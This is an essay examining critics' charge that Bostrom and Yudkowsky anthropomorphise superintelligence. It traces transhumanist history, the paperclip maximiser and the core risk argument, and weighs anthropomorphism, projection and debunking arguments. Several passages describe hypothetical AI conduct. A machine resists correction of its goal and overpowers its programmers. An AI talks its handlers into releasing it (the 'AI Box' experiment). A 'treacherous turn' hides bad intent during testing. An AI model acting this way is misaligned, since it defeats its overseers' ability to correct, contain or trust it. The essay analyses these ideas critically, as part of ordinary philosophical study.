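# Do Bostrom and Yudkowsky project human traits onto superintelligence?

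## Transhumanism and superintelligence in Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, are the best-known proponents of the idea that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human history. Both came to it through transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to far exceed present human limits of lifespan, mind and body. Critics from several fields reply that the machine they describe looks suspiciously human, because the two men have projected onto it our drives, our society's drives or our fears. One critic told The New Yorker, for its profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, that the debate is "really about religion, people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition". Bostrom thinks the danger of projection lies in expecting such machines to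 have humanlike motives. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that they need not have them, and called anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them, "a most fecund source of misconceptions" about such machines.

### From the Extropians to two institutes

The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957, for the hope that the human species might transcend itself. The movement now called transhumanism came later, and Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, gives much of the credit for it to Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California. With Tom Morrow, More launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992 ("extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy). More also wrote the first definition of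 transhumanism in its modern sense, and his own version had a libertarian slant that he later toned down. The Institute's most important product was probably its email list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. According to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom's career, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the list and often wrote to each other.

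In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics could take seriously. That April, in a message headed *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998), Bostrom asked how others explained transhumanism in conversation. He had been telling people that "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". After reading a version by Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student who later became his colleague, he proposed a new one, which kept the recommendation to overcome our limits, now by rational methods, and added a forecast that the human condition "will be dramatically transformed by technology".

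Accounts of transhumanism differ on how central the forecast of superintelligence is. The anthropologist Abou Farman, a critic of the movement, treats it as central. In *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) writes that transhumanists expect machine intelligence to become conscious and eventually to make "fleshy humans obsolete", as one stage in the unfolding of intelligence across the universe. Bostrom's history gives the forecast a smaller role. He reports that some transhumanists thought a sudden leap in machine intelligence likely and others did not, and adds that the programme of making enhancement safe and available to everyone does not depend on such a leap. So a person can be a transhumanist without believing in superintelligence, and an objection to one is not necessarily an objection to the other.

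Yudkowsky embraced the idea of the Singularity as a teenager, when he borrowed a book by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. Vinge used "singularity" for the point in history when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled his reaction: "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." His post *Sites* (November 1996) announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity". The page was meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", and it offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. By 1998 he no longer assumed that people would survive the Singularity, but he still wanted to bring it about.

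Both men then founded institutions, at first more out of hope than fear. Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an organisation for reaching the Singularity in *The Plan to Singularity*, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. Its purpose changed as Yudkowsky's views did. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, funded by a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Ough reports that its early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement and that it did not focus seriously on AI until the early 2010s. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy housed the institute until it closed in April 2024.

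### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book defines it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because single humans beat them at many tasks and their parts are too loosely joined to make one intellect. Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example. Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence is made of, allowing for cultured brain tissue as well as computers. His definition does not require consciousness or any particular motive,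 but it does use human performance as the standard of comparison.

The usual reason for expecting machines to far exceed that yardstick comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again, until human intelligence was far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom left out this condition when he quoted the passage in 2005, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

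In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and guessed that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". He declined to guess how human the later machines, designed by other machines, would be.

His reasoning gives the direction of change but not its speed. The speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which Yudkowsky later discussed as "cognitive reinvestment". In 2003, Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, since reaching human level looked much harder. A superintelligence could improve its hardware and its own source code, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it for almost nothing.

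### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's paperclip example, his most famous, takes up only a few sentences of the 2003 paper, in two places. He first uses it to show that a machine need not share human motives. Humans are rarely willing slaves, he observes, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to revolt. It could equally have an arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. He returns to the example when he lists what could go wrong.

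In the story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and its top goal becomes making as many paperclips as possible, with no stopping point. The machine has no reason to correct the mistake, because it ranks every option, including changing its own goal, by how well the option serves its current goal, and a machine that no longer valued paperclips would make fewer of them. The programmers cannot correct the mistake either, because the machine plans better than they do and can develop technologies they lack, so it could kill, persuade or block its opponents. It turns all of the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

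The claim that an agent will keep its goal depends on the agent having a definite goal structure with one clearly identified goal at the top. Bostrom grants that the claim need not hold for people, whose "complicated evolved mental ecology" of competing drives may contain no top goal. He recommends that designers build machines with such a structure, because a friendly goal would then last as well as a bad one.

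Bostrom doesn't mention killing people in either paperclip passage. Presumably, they die because of what happens to the planet. Later versions change the example. In Ough's, someone asks the system to improve the output of a paperclip factory, so the story becomes one about a careless order. In Levy's, from the 2026 interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, the AI destroys humanity because "resource-needy people are an impediment" to production. Bostrom's point in 2003 was that the goal has nothing to do with humans, but a reader who knows only Levy's version could easily think the example is about rivalry with them.

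### The argument in five premises

The paperclip example illustrates a general argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have each made in several ways. Critics have made their own lists of the premises it needs. The list in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, starts with the observation that thinking minds exist. The argument can be stated in five premises.

1. Superintelligence is possible. Bostrom's claim in 2003 was modest: nobody had good grounds for giving a negligible probability to its arrival within the lifetime of some people then alive.
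2. Its goals need not be ours. A machine can be extremely capable and still pursue something that people find worthless. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost any goal gives a reason to gain power. Whatever a machine pursues, it will usually get more of it if it survives, keeps its goal and controls resources, a pattern that goes by the name of instrumental convergence.
4. It would be capable enough to succeed. Bostrom imagines it developing molecular manufacturing, and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Even a machine that could communicate only through a text interface might talk its handlers into releasing it, and as preliminary evidence he cites Yudkowsky's "AI Box" experiment.
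5. Specifying good goals is hard. Programmers may make a plain mistake, as with the paperclips. They may also get the world they asked for and discover too late that it lacks something essential to human flourishing.

If all five claims hold, a superintelligence that people build before they know how to give it good goals will probably take control from them, and may well kill them. A bad goal is likely because goals are hard to specify. It would be catastrophic rather than a nuisance because the superintelligence would have reasons to seek power and the ability to get it. None of the five claims involves malice or consciousness.

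### Two books and a disagreement

Ough reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as one chapter of a planned book on catastrophic risks. In it Bostrom set out the premises about goals and power under their present names, compared several routes to superintelligence, including the emulation of human brains, and classified the ways people might keep control. He also described what he called the treacherous turn. A machine too weak to win a conflict may behave well because doing so serves its goal for now, so a clean record in testing is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. The book opens with a fable in which sparrows look for an owl egg, hoping to raise a strong helper, before any of them has worked out how to tame an owl. The fable fits the theory rather loosely, because an owl is a predator with evolved appetites and a paperclip maximiser is not. The book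 became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, when the machines in question were no longer hypothetical. Their largest addition concerns the fifth premise. In 2003 Bostrom had pictured designers who choose a top goal and write it into an explicit structure. In *EP 327*, a podcast interview with Soares, Rutt covers the book's newer themes: developers grow language models rather than building them piece by piece, the resulting networks are opaque, and there is a "problem of pointing minds" at any chosen target. On this account, programmers have no reliable way to give a system a goal, so they face a problem even if they choose the right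 one.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky now disagree openly about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain and want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, though more slowly. About 170,000 people already die each day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of disease.

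His simplest model supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching the machine carries a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when

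(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

That figure is a break-even point, not Bostrom's estimate of the danger. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be about 33 per cent. In fuller versions of the model, safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Under many settings, the best course in these versions is to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. Where the initial risk is extreme and safety research makes no progress, the best course in the model is never to launch.

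The calculation covers only people alive today. Levy pointed out to Bostrom that in the doomers' scenario nobody is born afterwards either. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned with that but was asking a different question here. In a note above the posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that an overall judgment about the best timeline would have to consider other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

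Levy calls the paper "quite a leap" from Bostrom's earlier work, but it is a smaller leap from the 2003 paper. There, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology in war. He now describes himself as a "fretful optimist". As Bostrom reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares would also still like to see a superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the planet through the transition.

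## Four charges that are often confused

Critics who find Bostrom and Yudkowsky's superintelligence too human make at least four different charges: anthropomorphism, anthropocentrism, projection and narcissism. The first two are faults in what somebody believes about the machine or about how much people matter, while the last two are explanations of why somebody believes it. Writers on AI often blur the difference. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), for example, uses "Artificial Mind Projection" for ascribing human-like minds to systems solely because they are fluent, which is anthropomorphism whatever its cause. Proving that a belief is mistaken does not show where it came from, or vice versa.

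### What would make each charge true

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them. Some scholars, such as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the word more broadly for any attribution of human-like properties to non-human things, warranted or not. On their definition, a vet who thinks a dog is anxious is anthropomorphising, even though the vet may well be right. Calling a claim anthropomorphic is a criticism only in the narrower sense, which Millière and Rathkopf (2024) also adopt in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. So a critic has to show that the trait is distinctively human and that nothing about the machine supports ascribing it. Humans need energy, for example, but that isn't a distinctively human trait, because bacteria and lorries need it too.

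Some traits require more evidence than others. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a chatbot's behaviour gives people a reasonable, though defeasible, basis for ascribing undemanding mental states to it, such as beliefs and desires. They urge much more caution about consciousness. The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous relies only on the undemanding kind, since a machine that reliably steers towards paperclips has a goal in the relevant sense whether or not it feels anything. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses "mechanomorphism" for the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism, which is to assume that an AI must behave like a stereotypical unthinking machine.

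Anthropocentrism is taking humans as the measure of other minds, or as the centre of value or of events. The word covers both a factual error and a moral position. *Anthropocentrism* (Hayward 1997), a paper on environmental ethics, describes the factual error as failing to see that the world is not arranged around how human beings are. The moral position gives human interests exclusive or arbitrary preference. Neither implies the other. An astronomer may know that people evolved late on an unremarkable planet and still think that only people matter. Someone who thinks God made the universe for people may also think that people owe kindness to animals.

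The factual error is to hold a mind to a human standard without any reason to think the standard applies. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawley, 2019) quotes Francis Bacon, who called it "a false assertion that the sense of man is the measure of things". Mylius, in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, describes a subtler version, in which people develop a concept by studying humans and then apply it to everything. "Intelligence" and "goal" are arguably such concepts, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky need to show that the words still mean something definite when applied to machines.

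The moral position is less obviously a fault. Hayward argues that every ethics contains some reference to humans, because people choose the criteria of value, and a value unlike anything people already care about could not guide their actions. He also thinks concern for one's own species is compatible with concern for others, just as self-love is. He objects to speciesism, which is arbitrary discrimination between species, and to human chauvinism, such as changing the criterion for moral respect whenever an animal turns out to meet it. By that standard, there is nothing wrong with not wanting a machine to kill everyone. A critic would have to show that Bostrom or Yudkowsky gives human interests arbitrary priority over those of animals or the machines.

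A charge of projection is a causal claim that people ascribe a trait to something else because they, or their society, have it. The charge holds only if the believers have the trait and would have imagined something different had they been different themselves. One way to check is to compare groups. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, recall that the Greek philosopher Xenophanes did this with gods. He noticed that African gods had dark eyes and Greek gods blue ones, like the people who worshipped them, and joked that cows would worship cowlike gods. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a charge of projection when he traces the fear of superintelligence to capitalism. His claim could be tested in a similar way, by checking whether people from less competitive societies imagine gentler machines.

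To call a belief narcissistic is to make a claim about motive, namely that people hold the belief because it makes them, or humanity, important, and would otherwise doubt it. The design theorist Benjamin Bratton has made this kind of charge about AI. The factual sort of anthropocentrism, by contrast, can be an honest mistake. Most astronomers before Copernicus put the Earth at the centre of the universe, many of them presumably because that is how the sky looks.

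### The charges applied to four cases

| Case | Anthropomorphism | Anthropocentrism | Projection | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot takes revenge | Yes, unless its design or training would produce revenge | Not necessarily | Possibly | Possibly |
| A paperclip maximiser | Not in its goal; disputed for its pursuit of resources | At most in the moral sense | Possibly | Possibly, but only for those giving the warning |
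| A machine ignores people | No | No | Possibly | Possibly, but only for those giving the warning |
| "It can't understand, because it doesn't think as we do" | No | Yes, with humans as the measure | No | Possibly, if the speaker wants humans to stay special |

The word "possibly" recurs in the last two columns because we can't determine from a story whether a claim about the person telling it is true. Even the machine that ignores people could be a projection, if the people who imagine it are indifferent to others.

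Revenge is the clearest example of anthropomorphism. Suppose a household robot kills its owner in revenge for past mistreatment. In people, resentment is an evolved disposition, and a machine does not acquire it just by being intelligent. Yudkowsky (2001) agrees with the critics here. He discussed retaliation in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in a chapter called "Beyond Anthropomorphism", next to a section headed "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". The charge would fail if the robot's makers had built in a rule of retaliation, or had trained it on enough human stories for it to pick one up. It also fails if the robot disables its owner because he is about to switch it off, since the robot is then preventing something, whereas revenge responds to what has already happened and may achieve nothing.

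The paperclip maximiser's goal is not a human one, and Bostrom chose it for that reason. Any anthropomorphism would be in the rest of the machine's behaviour. It never has enough, it guards its goal and it gathers resources without limit. Bostrom thinks these traits follow from having a goal at all, while critics think they describe a certain sort of person or company. Calling the outcome a catastrophe relies on human values, but by Hayward's argument every value judgment does so to some extent. Projection is a separate charge. Bostrom may have thought of an insatiable maximiser because he lives among firms that maximise profit, and it may still be possible to build one.

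A machine that takes no notice of people, whether it leaves them alone or blocks their sunlight, is hard to call either anthropomorphic or anthropocentric. The usual objection is that such a machine would surely hate us or at least find us interesting. That objection is more open to the charge of anthropocentrism, since it rests on the assumption that whatever happens must revolve around people.

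### Human thinking as the yardstick

Millière and Rathkopf discuss the last case in the table in their paper on how researchers test language models. They distinguish performance, meaning how well a system's behaviour meets some standard, from competence, the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student who knows the material can perform badly. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models mostly allow only for good performance without competence, so they discount a model's successes and treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias and divide it into two kinds.

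One kind, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. Their best example concerns sentences with nested clauses, where a reader must match a verb to a distant subject. A 2022 study found that people did this better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

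It can be hard to tell whether a difficulty is a side issue or part of the ability under test. One team found that language models matched people on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Critics repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse, which the critics took as evidence that the models could not reason by analogy. The first team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. If researchers could always explain a failure this way, no failure would count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model to find out which mechanism broke down.

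The other kind is mechanistic chauvinism, which is concluding that a model isn't really competent because it does something differently from people, even when it does it as well. Their example is addition. A program that looks up sums in a giant table cannot add, because it fails on any sum missing from the table, but a program that has learned a general method can, even if no human uses that method. It is therefore fair to object that a model has only memorised the answers, which anyone can test by changing the questions, but anthropocentric to object that it doesn't do the task as we do.

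Grzankowski and colleagues add that even a failed test needs interpreting. Language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but a model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

One objection is that researchers have no yardstick other than humans. Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and the models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers have to start from human abilities but should treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that every mind must meet. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mostly follows this advice, because it uses human performance only as a comparison. A critic could still ask whose interests determine the "domains of interest" in the definition.

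Beliefs about whether AI can think can distort judgment in either direction. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), about 90 per cent of participants could tell which text an AI had written. Those who thought AI could think overrated the AI's reasoning, while those who thought it couldn't overrated the reasoning in the human texts and relied more on how humanlike the style of reasoning was than on objective criteria.

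### How readily people see minds in things

Psychologists have good evidence that it takes very little to make people see a mind. As Freire and colleagues recount, people who watched a short animation of triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy. Knowing how a program works may not fully prevent this reaction. Hawley, a physicist, found himself cheering on a small neural network as it learned to add binary numbers, though he had never felt that way about the equation-solvers he had written for years. When he then rebuilt the network's arithmetic in a spreadsheet, his enthusiasm dropped only somewhat, and mostly because the work was tedious.

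Waytz and colleagues tested one possible cause in 2010. They suspected that people ascribe minds to things partly to understand and predict them. If so, unpredictable things should seem to have more of a mind. Thirty-two people each rated 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze, while others read that it would do one or the other. Each participant saw half the gadgets described as predictable and half as unpredictable. The two groups saw opposite halves, so differences between the gadgets themselves could not explain the result. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take these words literally.

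The unpredictable gadgets scored 2.02 on average and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they were not just giving higher marks to gadgets they liked. The sample was small, though, and both averages are close to the bottom of the scale. Participants did not think that gadgets such as alarm clocks had minds, but unpredictability made them slightly more inclined to think so.

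The result is somewhat relevant to superintelligence, which the young Yudkowsky thought was utterly incomprehensible. If unpredictability encourages people to see a mind, readers of such claims will probably imagine a more human machine than the argument implies, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky may do so too. This is a reason to check each trait they ascribe to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that any particular one is wrong.

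The evidence for projection in the strict sense is weaker. Waytz and colleagues report that people often use themselves as the default model for unfamiliar agents and tend to project their own beliefs and desires onto things that look human. This makes projection a plausible general mechanism. But the gadget study did not measure the participants' own traits, so it cannot show that ambitious people see ambition in machines, which is roughly what critics of Bostrom and Yudkowsky would need to establish.

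### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Suppose that a critic did establish projection. It would still be unclear what followed. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of an argument that explains a belief away:

1. Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That cause does not track the truth.
3. So the person is not justified in believing the claim.

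The conclusion is about the believer's justification, so the claim may still be true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Someone who relies on it has no good reason for their beliefs, but about half of those beliefs will be true. A critic can show from a belief's origin alone that it is probably false only if the source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

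Both premises are harder to establish than they look. Kahane cites the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. The disease doesn't undermine Marx's belief if it merely drew his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or if he began with a bad reason but later found good ones that came to sustain the belief. Every belief has some irrelevant causes in its history. Einstein, for example, might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. An irrelevant cause undermines a belief only if it fully explains the belief, so that nothing connected to the truth contributes. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, discuss a similar condition, on which a belief is undermined when its holder learns that no appropriate explanation links it to the truth.

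To reject a claim merely because of where it came from is to commit the genetic fallacy. But critics can be wrongly accused of this fallacy, because sometimes the origin is all there is to examine. Kahane notes that debunking has most force when people have run out of reasons and are relying on intuition. If someone simply feels that a very clever machine would want to rule, and a critic shows that the feeling comes from living among ambitious people, then nothing is left to support the belief. Klement adds cases where the existence of the belief is itself the evidence. If someone argues that superintelligence must be dangerous because so many clever people fear it, then it matters why they fear it, and "they are projecting" is a relevant answer. That answer is not adequate against a step-by-step argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, because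 the critic then has to find the faulty step.

Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) reaches much the same view. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Without such clear evidence, Yudkowsky thinks, people should pay attention to where their ideas came from, but "if technical arguments exist, they get priority". The argument about superintelligence has more support than a bare intuition but less than the structure of benzene. It includes technical arguments, but no experiment has settled them, and judging how likely each premise is still takes a good deal of intuition. Explaining the belief as projection could fairly lower one's trust in those judgments, but the technical arguments would still need an answer.

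The same method can be used against sceptics. Kahane lists vanity, self-interest and pessimism among the things that distort belief. Pessimism might explain why some people expect a catastrophe, but vanity might also explain why others cannot accept that a machine could outthink them.

Yudkowsky also advises people to be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they later rejected. He has some reason to apply this advice to himself. He has abandoned the hurry and much of the hope of his teenage writings on the Singularity, but he has kept their forecast of minds far beyond ours. By his own rule, he should have re-examined that forecast from the beginning, though he might still have been right to keep it.

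## The two authors' own case against anthropomorphism

Bostrom and Yudkowsky criticized anthropomorphism in others before most of their critics accused them of it. Yudkowsky devoted a chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* to the mistake in June 2001, and Bostrom warned against it in 2003, more than a decade before *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. They criticized films and science fiction that showed machines rebelling, bearing grudges or putting themselves first, and fellow futurists who expected this. Yudkowsky thought Hollywood had trained people "to worry about exactly the wrong things", and he did not mean his criticism to reassure anyone.

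### The machine that does not punch back

Yudkowsky argues that an AI punched on the nose would have no urge to punch back unless its makers had built one in. A person would punch back, or would have to make an effort not to, because adrenaline flows and fists form without any conscious decision. Retaliation in people is an instinct with many parts that evolved to work together, and an instinct that complex would not appear in source code by accident. A very inexperienced AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. One that knew a little about people would realise that the attacker would follow it, and would start to wonder about the attacker's motives. It might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should punch itself every so often.

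To think of punching back, the machine would also have to understand that the attacker meant to harm it in particular, that two parties can be opponents, as in chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. That last fact is why retaliation helped our ancestors. A machine could learn all this and decide that retaliation would serve its goals, but it would then retaliate only as a means to those goals and would stop when retaliation no longer helped.

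People who argued with Yudkowsky often answered that the machine would turn a useful tactic, such as hitting back, into an instinct, because instincts are faster. Yudkowsky replies that neurons run at about 200 steps a second, too slowly for a person in a fight to reason everything out. A processor that runs two billion steps a second loses almost no time by working out the decision afresh, and it avoids hitting back when that would damage its goals.

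In a footnote, Yudkowsky allows that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature, but he thinks it would be about as likely to strangle the attacker or burst into tears. The footnote matters more now than in 2001, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing.

### Selfishness as an addition

Yudkowsky uses "selfishness" to mean any set of goals that centres on whoever has them, not just bad behaviour. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved animals have goals of this kind, and people tend to imagine an unselfish machine as a person who has suppressed their own interests and expect those interests to break out. Yudkowsky answers that self-centred goals are "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". If someone asked a young Friendly AI (his term for one that reliably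 benefits people) about its own welfare, it would reply, "The welfare of what?" It could still have reasons to protect itself, and would maintain its own parts much as a person looks after a useful computer.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about self-serving beliefs. He imagines four equally able candidates for tribal chief. The first admits to wanting the perks, and the second promises only to do as well as anybody else. The third wants to serve the tribe and honestly overrates himself, while the fourth tells the same flattering story as a lie. The third does best because the tribe is good at spotting liars, so evolution favoured people who sincerely think too well of themselves. A machine without that history is as likely to be biased in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself, and it has no reason to resent a low rank. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might well exterminate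 humanity, but he guaranteed that it would not make a speech about humans having had their time.

The chapter has a section on "anthropomorphic capitalism", about sixteen years before Chiang traced the fear of superintelligence to capitalism. Some futurists had argued that selfish AIs competing for resources would outperform AIs that shared a goal. Yudkowsky replied that people rely on trade because evolution could not produce cooperation among them on any other basis. He argued that AIs with a shared goal could use markets wherever markets worked, as well as arrangements unavailable to selfish agents.

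This depends on how people build the AI. If they bred AIs in competition with one another, selfishness might come back. Yudkowsky considered this, and thought that selecting programs by their scores on assigned problems would be more likely to produce an AI that wanted to solve assigned problems. He also thought self-flattering beliefs would require social life, politics and something like a face that gives away lies. These arguments are reasonable, but in 2001 he had no experiments to support them.

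### Why people picture human minds

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky (2006) explains why people so easily make the mistake of anthropomorphism. In his example, a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. If the genes are independent, the chance that an individual has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An adaptation that almost never works gives natural selection little to favour, so complex machinery can evolve only from parts that nearly everyone already has. Human minds therefore share the same basic design. Anthropologists don't report it as a discovery that a new tribe eats food and tells stories, and people barely notice such shared traits because they only compare themselves with each other.

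Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human being. The easiest way to predict what another person would do was to imagine being in their place, which works because human minds are so alike. Someone who tries this with a different kind of mind will still come up with predictions, but will have no sign that they are worthless.

Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Participants firmly professed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described someone who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth, and made the same mistake, though somewhat less often. So people can picture a machine as a person even when they believe it is nothing like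 one.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the cover of an old pulp magazine, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a giant insect would want her. He treated her attractiveness as a property that any observer would notice, though it depended on the tastes of men like him. Yudkowsky then imagines the artist replying that an advanced insect would discover that human skin is nicer than a hard shell and re-engineer itself to prefer it. But an insect that likes shells has no wish to start liking skin. The artist's defense still assumes the human preference, but at an earlier step, where it is harder to see. The same mistake could be hidden in any long argument about superintelligence, including Yudkowsky's.

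### Replacing "mind" with "optimisation process"

According to Yudkowsky, many biologists once made a similar mistake by predicting what evolution would do from what they would do in its place. He says the results were mostly nonsense, which critics began to correct in the late 1960s. Natural selection produces eyes and wings without wanting anything. Yudkowsky uses the term "optimisation process" for anything that steers outcomes towards a narrow target, including both natural selection and human planning.

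In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky writes that he used to think of evolution and intelligence as a pair of opposites. Then he tried to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that was neither, but that still forced events towards a particular result. Comparing the three, he saw that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He decided that the word "goal" was "still empathic language", because it makes people imagine an agent that wants things. They then ask whether the agent might be wise enough to choose a better goal, which they wouldn't be tempted to ask about a physical effect.

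In the post, Yudkowsky also admits to a mistake of his own. In 2002 he believed he was against humanlike AI, but he still took the human brain as his starting point. When a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed this out, Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it well enough. He later called this reply an excuse and compared it to thinking that a flying machine needs feathers. One commenter then reasonably asked whether he had a workable alien design himself.

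Another commenter, Roko, objected that the new term carried its own assumptions. Yudkowsky seemed to treat every mind as a machine that scores possible futures and pursues the one with the highest score, and Roko said his own mind did not work like that. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not such machines but thought the insight still held. I think Roko had a point, because the new vocabulary avoids attributing lust and resentment to a superintelligence but can easily lead people to assume it is an idealised planner, which no one has shown it must resemble.

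### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky pictures all the ways a mind could work as a map. Humans fill a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and the rest is for everything else. He says two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Bostrom uses the same picture in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that the personalities of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the bawdy television comedian, seem vastly different to us because we can compare them only with other humans. If we saw their brains side by side, he says, we might not be able to tell whose was whose.

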